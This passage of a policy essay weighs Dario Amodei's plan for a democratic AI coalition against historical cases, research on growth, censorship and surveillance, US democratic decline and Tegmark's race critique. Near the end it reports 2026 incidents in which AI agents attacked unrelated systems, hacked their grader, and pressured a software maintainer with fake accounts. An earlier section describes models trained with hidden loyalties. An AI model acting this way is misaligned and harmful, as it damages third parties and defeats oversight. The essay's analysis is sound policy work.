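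For AI, this suggests that the form of the help would matter a great deal. A coalition that rents out its models can cut off a country that breaks the agreement, but it can't take back weights it has handed over or training it has given engineers. Renting therefore gives the coalition more influence, but it also makes the commitment problem worse, because the recipient would depend on a supplier that could later raise its demands. Japan and South Korea accepted that kind of dependence on an ally that also protected them, but China would have much less reason to.

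Influence also depends on having few competitors. Russia now dominates the export market for reactors, and Miller warns that if the United States demands too much, such as a formal promise never to enrich uranium, countries can buy from Russia instead. Similarly, a government that dislikes the coalition's conditions could use a slightly worse Chinese AI model that comes with no conditions about democracy. The Soviet Union also competed with Atoms for Peace this way. Fuhrmann's later book covers Soviet nuclear aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative.

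### What happened to Libya

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. He had been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months and wanted to end his isolation. American and British experts removed the equipment, American companies returned, and by 2006 the United States had restored full diplomatic relations and taken Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

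Libya also wanted a security guarantee and didn't get one, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who took part in the talks, said one of his father's main worries was that Western countries might later support an uprising against him. Libyans rose up in February 2011. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's army for seven months. The rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the lesson was to stay strong and never trust NATO, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

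Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, a North Korean spokesman called Libya's earlier disarmament "an invasion tactic," according to The Japan Times' *Sanctions won't stop Pyongyang* (2016). North Korea already had nuclear weapons and had no intention of giving them up, so Libya may mostly have given it a better argument for keeping them. American officials later strengthened that argument. In 2018, John Bolton, the national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning the 2003 disarmament deal. President Trump and Vice President Pence used the same phrase for the 2011 intervention, which turned a disarmament proposal into a threat, as the Journal of International Affairs' *The Wrong Model* explains.

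This case is easy to read too much into. Libya was years away from a bomb, and had it kept trying, the United States might have attacked sooner, as it had just attacked Iraq. Gaddafi got more than seven years of trade and respectability from the deal. His own people began the revolt, and he had threatened to hunt down the rebels house by house. But none of this would reassure another autocrat much. Even if nobody lied to Gaddafi in 2003, eight years later Washington and London had different leaders, who faced a situation nobody had planned for, and he had nothing left to deter them with.

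Elected governments change often, which makes it especially hard to keep a bargain meant to last for decades. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump withdrew in May 2018, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites.

Some autocratic regimes have accepted a similar offer and survived. Egypt was a Soviet client until the 1970s, when Anwar Sadat switched sides. He made peace with Israel in 1979, and the United States has since given Egypt more than a billion dollars in military aid in most years. Islamist officers killed Sadat in 1981, partly because of the peace, but his regime stayed in power. The United States did not make him hold free elections, and Egypt has remained an autocracy apart from a short political opening after 2011. A deal is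 much easier for an autocrat to accept if it includes a promise not to interfere with his power at home. The European Union demanded far more from countries that wanted to join, and its offer worked best where voters could remove a leader who refused the terms.

If Amodei's coalition wants China to stop competing militarily, it will probably have to offer something like the Egyptian deal. Democracy in China would then have to come from within.

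### Whether prosperity brings democracy

Amodei thought better lives and free information might gradually move politics inside autocracies toward democracy. The argument about better lives is that people want more self-expression once their other needs are met. He thought that in a "dream scenario" AI might help poor countries' economies grow by as much as 20 percent a year, which would make them about six times larger in ten years.

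American leaders made a similar bet on China. Bill Clinton came into office promising to be tougher on China, and in 1993 he made the annual renewal of its normal trade terms depend on progress in human rights. China made few of the changes he asked for, American companies lobbied hard to keep the trade, and a year later he dropped the condition. In March 2000, when he asked Congress to make the terms permanent, he joked that controlling the internet would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He argued that joining the World Trade Organization would bring China economic freedom and that political change would tend to follow.

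China joined the World Trade Organization on December 11, 2001. Its output per person rose from about $1,000 that year to more than $13,000 in 2024. Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, predicted in 1996 that China would be a democracy by around 2015. In 2007 he revised his prediction, saying Freedom House would rate China Partly Free by 2015 and Free by 2025. Freedom House has rated it Not Free throughout. Journalists, lawyers and people writing online had somewhat more freedom in the 2000s, but the Communist Party restricted them again, especially after Xi Jinping took over in 2012. In 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms.

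Trade may still have done some good, since nobody knows how a poorer and more isolated China would have turned out. But China got its permanent trade terms without having to make political reforms, so granting them did not test a conditional offer. The episode of 1993 and 1994 came closer to such a test, and the United States gave in. A coalition that withheld AI from a market as large as China's would face the same pressure from its own companies.

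We can't tell from one country whether growth produces democracy. Political scientists have known since the 1950s that rich countries are more often democratic, but that might be because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or because countries become democracies for various reasons and only the rich ones stay democratic.

In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), a study of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that higher incomes mainly helped existing democracies survive. Dictatorships did not become much more likely to fall as they grew richer. But democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, lasted only about eight years on average, and no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income was $6,055 per person. On this view, AI-driven growth would protect existing democracies but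 do little to create new ones.

Other researchers have challenged this. In 2003, Carles Boix and Susan Stokes looked at data going back to the nineteenth century and found that growth had also helped bring about democracy. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past and found that the link between income and democracy mostly disappeared. They thought events centuries ago had put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. Boix later found that growth helps democracy most when all the great powers are democracies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

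Daniel Treisman offered another explanation in 2015. He found that growth helps a dictator survive in office, but that a richer country is more likely to become democratic once he is gone. Spain fits this pattern. Its economy grew quickly in the last 15 years of Francisco Franco's rule, and within three years of his death in 1975 it had held free elections and adopted a new constitution. If Treisman is right, the coalition might have to wait for rulers to die, and the medicines it offers could make that wait much longer. In September 2025, a microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

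It's also unclear whether growth from AI would have the political effects that earlier growth had. A government whose economy runs on educated workers needs their cooperation and taxes, which gives those workers some bargaining power. Governments funded by oil need much less from their citizens, and oil has generally helped autocrats stay in power. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have the same effect by doing the work people now do. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that most people might eventually be unable to contribute much to an economy run by AI. People in such a country could be healthy and comfortable and still have no way to put pressure on the government.

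### Whether uncensored information would be enough

Amodei's other mechanism is free information. He thought democracies probably wouldn't need propaganda of their own if they could get past the censors.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested something close to this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Starting in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group a free tool for getting past China's internet censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news by sending them newsletters and paying small rewards for quiz answers that students could find on blocked sites such as the *New York Times*.

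Free access alone had almost no effect. About half of the students who got only the tool never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on foreign news sites. The students who also got encouragement read much more, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and were more likely to say the system needed to change. They passed a little of what they learned on to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that demand was so low, and information spread so slowly between people, that the censorship system could survive even if many citizens had free access.

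This result partly supports Amodei. Information did change minds, so censorship isn't pointless. But people have to want the information, and unblocking it doesn't make them want it. The experiment also measured opinions and plans. Some of the students who had read the most planned to leave the country, and their departure would probably make the government safer.

Foreign media can even help a dictatorship. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret. They found that access to West German television made people more satisfied with the communist government, probably because it entertained them.

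But people sometimes find political news while looking for something else. In September 2014, China blocked Instagram during the protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users got tools to evade the block to keep sharing pictures, then joined Twitter and Facebook and began to read about politics there. Similarly, someone might use a foreign chatbot for homework or medical advice and, months later, ask it about the killings around Tiananmen Square.

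At present, that person is more likely to be using a Chinese chatbot. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. Users can tell that the government is hiding something when a website is blocked, but they may not notice that a chatbot's smooth answer is incomplete.

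American models have this problem too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese state propaganda in the text that companies use to train their models. Commercial models gave more favorable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. So a coalition that wanted to offer uncensored AI would have to counter the propaganda's influence on its models as well as get them past the firewall.

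Getting the AI past China's firewall would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and Anthropic has tried to keep Chinese companies from using its models through other countries. The coalition would have to give ordinary Chinese people access without also giving it to the army and the AI companies. A small model that runs offline on a phone might get around the firewall, since censors would then have to search the phones themselves. But such a model would be much weaker than the best ones, and the Chinese government could punish people for having it.

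### When the government has AI too

The best evidence on how AI affects protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports of about 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras, usually within about three months.

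The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People protest more on fine days than in heavy rain, for reasons that have nothing to do with the government. In places that had bought a lot of facial recognition, good weather produced a much smaller increase in protests than elsewhere. The purchases also funded better AI, which made repression easier. Companies that won government contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years, including commercial products.

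The study is limited because news reports miss many protests, particularly where the police are good at keeping them quiet, and because places that buy a lot of cameras may also hire more police. Surveillance also doesn't stop every protest. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks. But police used phone data and cameras to track down some of the participants, and the protests did not grow into a lasting movement.

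Amodei now fears surveillance far more powerful than facial recognition. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could read and understand all of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who had never said so openly. He also wrote that AI companions that had gathered information about someone for years could shape that person's opinions. In 2024 he hoped that AI might favor democracy everywhere, but by 2026 he thought AI-enabled totalitarianism might be "the default outcome" within China. He imagined a world of rival blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose governments would be very hard to overthrow.

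These two views are less contradictory than they look. His hope in 2024 applied only to a world where democracies control the most powerful AI, and his fear applies to autocracies that have powerful AI of their own. But to watch his own citizens, an autocrat only needs a model much better than anything they have, and a government whose AI is a year or two behind the best could easily have one.

Amodei's most worrying point is that AI could replace the people who carry out a dictator's orders. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators pass, and the East German government fell apart within weeks. In Serbia, Srđa Popović and his friends spent two years trying to win over the police, and when crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade in 2000, most of the police did little to stop them. The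 AI version of Popović that Amodei imagined could help dissidents organize, but it could do much less to help them if drones had replaced the police.

The coalition could try to keep such tools away from the autocracies that accept its offer, by sharing medicines but not models or drones. But China already sells facial recognition systems to other governments. Amodei also warns that several autocracies could seize the large data centers that foreign companies have built there and run the AI for their own purposes.

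## Would the leading democracies stay democratic, allied and in control of their AI?

The leading democracies might stay democratic, allied and in control of their AI, but all three look less certain than they did in the 1990s. American voters took both chambers of Congress from the president's party in November 2026, so elections can still change who governs. But Congress restrains the president less than it used to, and several allies are trying to depend less on the United States. In 2026, AI agents built by American companies also broke into real computer systems during tests.

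### How democratic is the United States?

Amodei's coalition would depend heavily on the United States, which has most of the chips and nearly all of the leading AI companies outside China. The ratings below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026). V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1, Freedom House from 0 to 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit from 0 to 10.

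| Rating of the United States | 2006 | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House | 93 | 90 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 8.22 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

According to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem's score for the United States fell more in 2025 than in any other year since its data begin in 1789. The country dropped from 20th place in the world to 51st, and its score returned to its level of 1965, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. It now scores below every other member of the G7 and lower than at any time in the 1990s.

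Weaker checks by Congress contributed the most to this decline. V-Dem's score for how well the legislature restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than 100 years, because experts thought Congress had become unlikely to investigate the executive even for illegal acts. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

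Freedom House still rates the United States Free. Its report gave the country full marks for its presidential and congressional elections, but only two points out of four for whether elected officials determine policy. A spending dispute had shut down much of the government for 43 days, and the House of Representatives held fewer votes than in any year since 2001 except 2020. The country's total score has fallen by 12 points since 2005, under presidents of both parties.

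The two organizations disagree about how much has changed recently. Freedom House's score fell only two points from 2023 to 2025, while V-Dem's fell by more than a quarter. Freedom House adds up the scores for 25 questions, many of which have the same answers as before, while V-Dem's index gives more weight to checks on the executive. V-Dem's index is probably more useful to someone who thinks the main danger is an unrestrained president.

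Some critics say the experts who rate democracies are biased, as in *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, an opinion piece on the conservative website Liberty Nation. American political scientists lean left, and Little and Meng's general worry about experts becoming stricter also applies here. V-Dem's steering committee pointed out that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, so its experts haven't simply marked everyone down. But that doesn't rule out a bias about the United States in particular.

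Experts' ratings have also risen since. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists gave American democracy an average of 60 out of 100 in July, up from 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 recorded shortly before Trump returned to office. That is close to their ratings of Mexico and Poland and far below Canada's 88. Asked to choose a description, 55 percent said the country had fair elections and moderate checks on power, while 41 percent said it had unfair elections and weak checks. These experts have tended to be too pessimistic, and Bright Line Watch adjusts some of their forecasts to correct for this.

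The midterm elections on November 3, 2026 were a better test of US democracy than any survey. According to Kenworthy's *The 2026 US Midterms* (2026), the Trump administration tried to restrict early voting, block some people from voting and throw out some results, and it lost all 30 court cases. Nobody seized ballot boxes or voting machines, which some people had feared. Turnout was about 49 percent, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s, and the Democrats won about 57 percent of the seats in the House and 55 percent in the Senate.

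McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, concluded that Trump's "autocratic project is now winding down." A month earlier, as McFaul notes, Levitsky and Way had written that the United States had crossed into competitive authoritarianism. The election doesn't quite prove them wrong, because oppositions sometimes win under such regimes, as Hungary's did in April. But the administration lost every court case about the election and then lost the election, so it has much less control than Orbán had at his height. Kenworthy still worries about wealthy donors and states redrawing their districts to favor one party.

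Trump also remains president until January 2029. Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, reported that Trump promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats. In July, Bright Line Watch's experts expected their rating of US democracy in 2032 to be 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. The expected rating therefore varies by 23 points depending on one election, and a lasting order led by the United States would have to survive a similar risk every four years.

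Few people in the 1990s worried about whether the leading democracies would stay democratic. Al Gore lost the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes in Florida, and he conceded the day after the Supreme Court stopped a recount. Twenty years later, Donald Trump refused to concede a much clearer defeat, and his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from counting the electoral votes.

### How AI could make a coup easier

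Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Coup plotters, like dictators, have always needed the help of people who can refuse. In the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. The Soviet Union might not have broken up that year if the plotters had commanded machines instead of people.

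A plot is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If AI can replace all but five of them, the chance rises to about 77 percent. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal encourages others, but that also makes large plots harder to keep together.

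Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and do so openly, in the name of efficiency. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally until it was running important systems, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

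None of this is possible yet on the scale a coup would need. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a plotter with a few thousand armed drones would face a much larger force that doesn't take his orders. AI could also make coups harder. Developers could train models to refuse to help with one, and a model that refused reliably would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies and governments to agree on rules requiring such refusals, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems.

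Sharing access like this is in tension with Amodei's strategy. The further ahead one country's AI gets, the fewer people can check what its government or companies are doing with it. Keeping the best models secret would help preserve a lead over China, but would also make it easier for a few people at home to monopolize them.

### The limits Amodei wants on democracies

Amodei has become more worried about whether democracies with advanced AI would stay democratic. In January 2026, he said that people need AI-armed democracies to fight off autocracies, but that these democracies, like an immune system, might turn on the people they protect. He ranked them second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the most serious threats of AI-enabled tyranny, and he also listed AI companies. He noted that the usual safeguards against a government turning its army on its own people may fail because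 AI tools need so few people to operate them.

He says democracies should use AI for defense "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He would completely rule out two uses, mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda. American law already forbids much domestic surveillance, but he thinks it has gaps. The government could probably record every conversation on the street without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. He would support new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

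He finds it harder to say what to do about fully autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them to defend places like Taiwan. He mainly fears that with too few "fingers on the button," a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive directly help oversee such weapons. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without supervision.

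These limits are sensible, but someone has to enforce them against a president who doesn't want them. That job would mostly fall to Congress, and V-Dem thinks Congress's power over the president declined more in 2025 than any other institution's. The new majority may be more willing to use that power, but it would still need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law over a veto.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

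Amodei's company, Anthropic, soon tried to get the American government to accept two such limits. It had been supplying Claude to the Defense Department, which in early 2026 wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying.

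Courts have split over this. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

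The government has a reasonable argument. An army can't rely on a system that its maker might alter or restrict during a war. Voters choose the president, who appoints the people in charge of the military, and nobody elected Amodei. If Congress thinks the law permits too much surveillance, it can change the law. A company that sets its own rules for the army takes a decision away from the public.

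Anthropic could answer that suppliers often put conditions on what they sell, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as it did. Current models also make mistakes that could kill the wrong people if no human checks their decisions. The government also didn't just end a contract, but declared the company a security risk, which warned other AI companies what might happen if they asked for similar limits.

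The fear of secret loyalties partly supports the appeals court's reasoning, since a company that can quietly change the army's AI has dangerous power. But Anthropic had asked for its limits openly, and outside inspection of the models would guard against hidden influence much better than forbidding a company to state its conditions.

The government has also shown that it can take a company's models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models and said it did not require licenses. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), on the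 legal website Lawfare, argues that the system works as a licensing system anyway. According to The Information, the administration was refusing as of early November to release information about how the system works.

Governments have good reasons to check a model with strong hacking abilities before it goes on sale, and a government that couldn't do so would have little control over AI. But if the rules are secret, companies and voters can't tell whether officials are judging a model's safety or punishing a company they dislike. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democratic governments and AI companies would have to work closely together, but in 2026 the leading democracy and one of its leading AI companies were fighting in court over who controls the models.

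### Does Washington still want the role?

In 1992, Pentagon planners drafted a strategy for preventing any new rival from emerging. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 clearly rejects that ambition, and with it an American-led eternal 1991. It criticizes foreign policy elites who "convinced themselves that permanent American domination of the entire world" was good for the country.

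The administration still wants the United States to be the strongest country, though. The same strategy calls for the world's most powerful military and for American technology and standards to lead in AI. It also aims to stop other countries from dominating the world or, in some cases, their own regions. But it largely abandons the political purpose that Amodei had in mind. It seeks good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change," and it is harsher about European governments than about most autocracies. So the United States might well seek a lead in AI and then not use it to promote democracy.

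The United States has also been inconsistent about keeping its AI lead over China, changing its policy several times in two years. Amodei's plan starts by denying China advanced chips. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than it could legally sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026, his administration tightened the rules on data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A plan to hold a rival back for decades would need much more consistency.

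In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The partnership resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, securing the supply chain. Qatar and the Emirates offer money, energy and places to build data centers, but they are monarchies without competitive national elections, and members don't have to promise political reform.

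Including some non-democracies may be a realistic way to start. NATO's founding members included Portugal, which was a dictatorship until 1974, and the alliance still protected democracy in the rest of Western Europe. But Portugal couldn't have used its membership to become a major military power. A monarchy with some of the world's largest data centers might be able to run powerful AI for its own purposes, as Amodei has warned.

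### What the other democracies are doing

In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. He withdrew the threat within days, but by then Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was in "a rupture, not a transition." Carney said the old order was not coming back and middle powers should act together, because each is weak when negotiating alone with a much stronger country. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers," meaning the great powers and the giant cloud computing companies.

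*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped to write, proposes that middle powers pool their money, researchers and computing power to build their own advanced AI. Others have suggested an "Airbus for AI," after the company that several European countries built up to compete with Boeing. Airbus's success is encouraging, but the company took decades to catch up.

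Money is the main difficulty for middle powers that want to build their own AI models together. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven very large computing centers for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. At the start of 2026, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion between them that year, mostly on data centers. A group of middle powers could probably build models good enough for most government work, but it's much less likely to match the best American ones soon.

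The allies have more power over the supply chain. It depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan, and also on South Korea, which makes most of the specialized memory that AI chips need, and Japan, which supplies essential materials and equipment. When the United States first restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2022, it had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join in, which took several months. If they changed their minds, China could catch up much sooner. So the American lead depends on the allies more than American military superiority did in 1991, when the United States could have won the Gulf War almost by itself.

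A second group of democracies with strong AI would help Amodei's hopes in some ways. If one member became an autocracy, or a small group seized power there, the others could resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want more than one group to have the most capable AI for much the same reason. But the democracies would then divide their chips and researchers, spies would have more companies to steal from, and more governments would have to agree before anyone slowed down.

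Allies also quarreled with Washington in the 1990s, over trade and over the war in Bosnia. But no American president threatened an ally's territory, and Central European countries were asking to join NATO. Allied governments may still prefer American protection to the alternatives, and most NATO members have promised to spend much more on defense. But unlike in the 1990s, some allies now plan for the possibility that the United States won't be on their side.

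### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark objected in 2024 that a race would end with AI beyond human control, which would be a problem even for a perfectly democratic and united coalition. He calls the competition a suicide race because the winner, unlike the winner of an arms race, would not control what it had built.

He proposed that governments allow only "tool AI", systems that their makers can show they control. Companies would have to prove this before release, as drug companies must show a medicine is safe. He thinks the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to impose such rules at home, because the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want to lose power to a machine either. The two could then press other countries to do the same.

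The main reply is that permanent autocracy may be a more likely danger than losing control of AI. Amodei thinks loss of control is a real risk, but he rejects the idea that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. He wrote in January that the theoretical arguments for it rest on many hidden assumptions, such as that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and that the models his company studies are much more complicated. If companies can keep AI under control, it matters a great deal which government they answer to.

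Both sides could agree on how bad each outcome would be and still disagree about what to do, because an AI-powered dictatorship is possible only if the dictator can control the AI. The chance of either disaster is the chance of losing control of AI, plus the chance of keeping control multiplied by the chance that an autocracy then dominates.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10 percent if the democracies race and 5 percent if they slow down, while a pessimist puts it at 50 and 20 percent. Both think that if people keep control, an autocracy has a 10 percent chance of dominating the world, or 40 percent if the democracies slow down and China doesn't. The table gives the total chance of either disaster.

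| | Democracies race | Democracies slow down alone | China slows down too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about control | 19% | 43% | 15% |
| Pessimist about control | 55% | 52% | 28% |

The optimist would much rather race than slow down alone, while the pessimist would slightly prefer to slow down alone. But both would do best with an agreement that includes China. Tegmark and supporters of the entente therefore disagree partly about whether China would keep such an agreement, and whether anyone could verify that it did.

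Tegmark has also answered that fear of dictatorship is no reason to build something nobody can control. He argues that democracies could defend themselves with powerful AI that stays within safe limits, and that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. This argument is strong if people can tell where the limits are. But a system may pass every test and then behave differently when it has more power, so a country might exceed the limits without knowing it.

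### What AI agents did in 2026

When Tegmark wrote, most of the evidence about AI escaping control came from theory and small experiments. That changed in 2026 with what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

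Other companies had similar problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide this. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

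A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that it reran the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

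These incidents support Tegmark's claim that companies don't fully control what they build. The agents were mostly pursuing tasks too aggressively, and people stopped them, so the incidents don't show that a model is trying to take over. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But their output also included more statements that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain when a model doesn't treat the situation as a test.

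Amodei now accepts part of Tegmark's case, that companies should slow down. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." As a first step, he wants each company to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, so the evaluators can check its safety work and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

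Amodei still rejects a halt. In November he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Tegmark would instead make companies show that a system is controllable before they release it. The White House has taken smaller steps. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and it asked American companies to accept outside checks similar to those Amodei proposed.

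People are struggling to control the leading country's own AI systems, which would also be the source of its military superiority. In the early 1990s, by contrast, fears of losing control of weapons centered on the nuclear arms that the Soviet Union had left in four new countries. The United States helped pay to secure and dismantle them, and few people doubted that it could control its own weapons.
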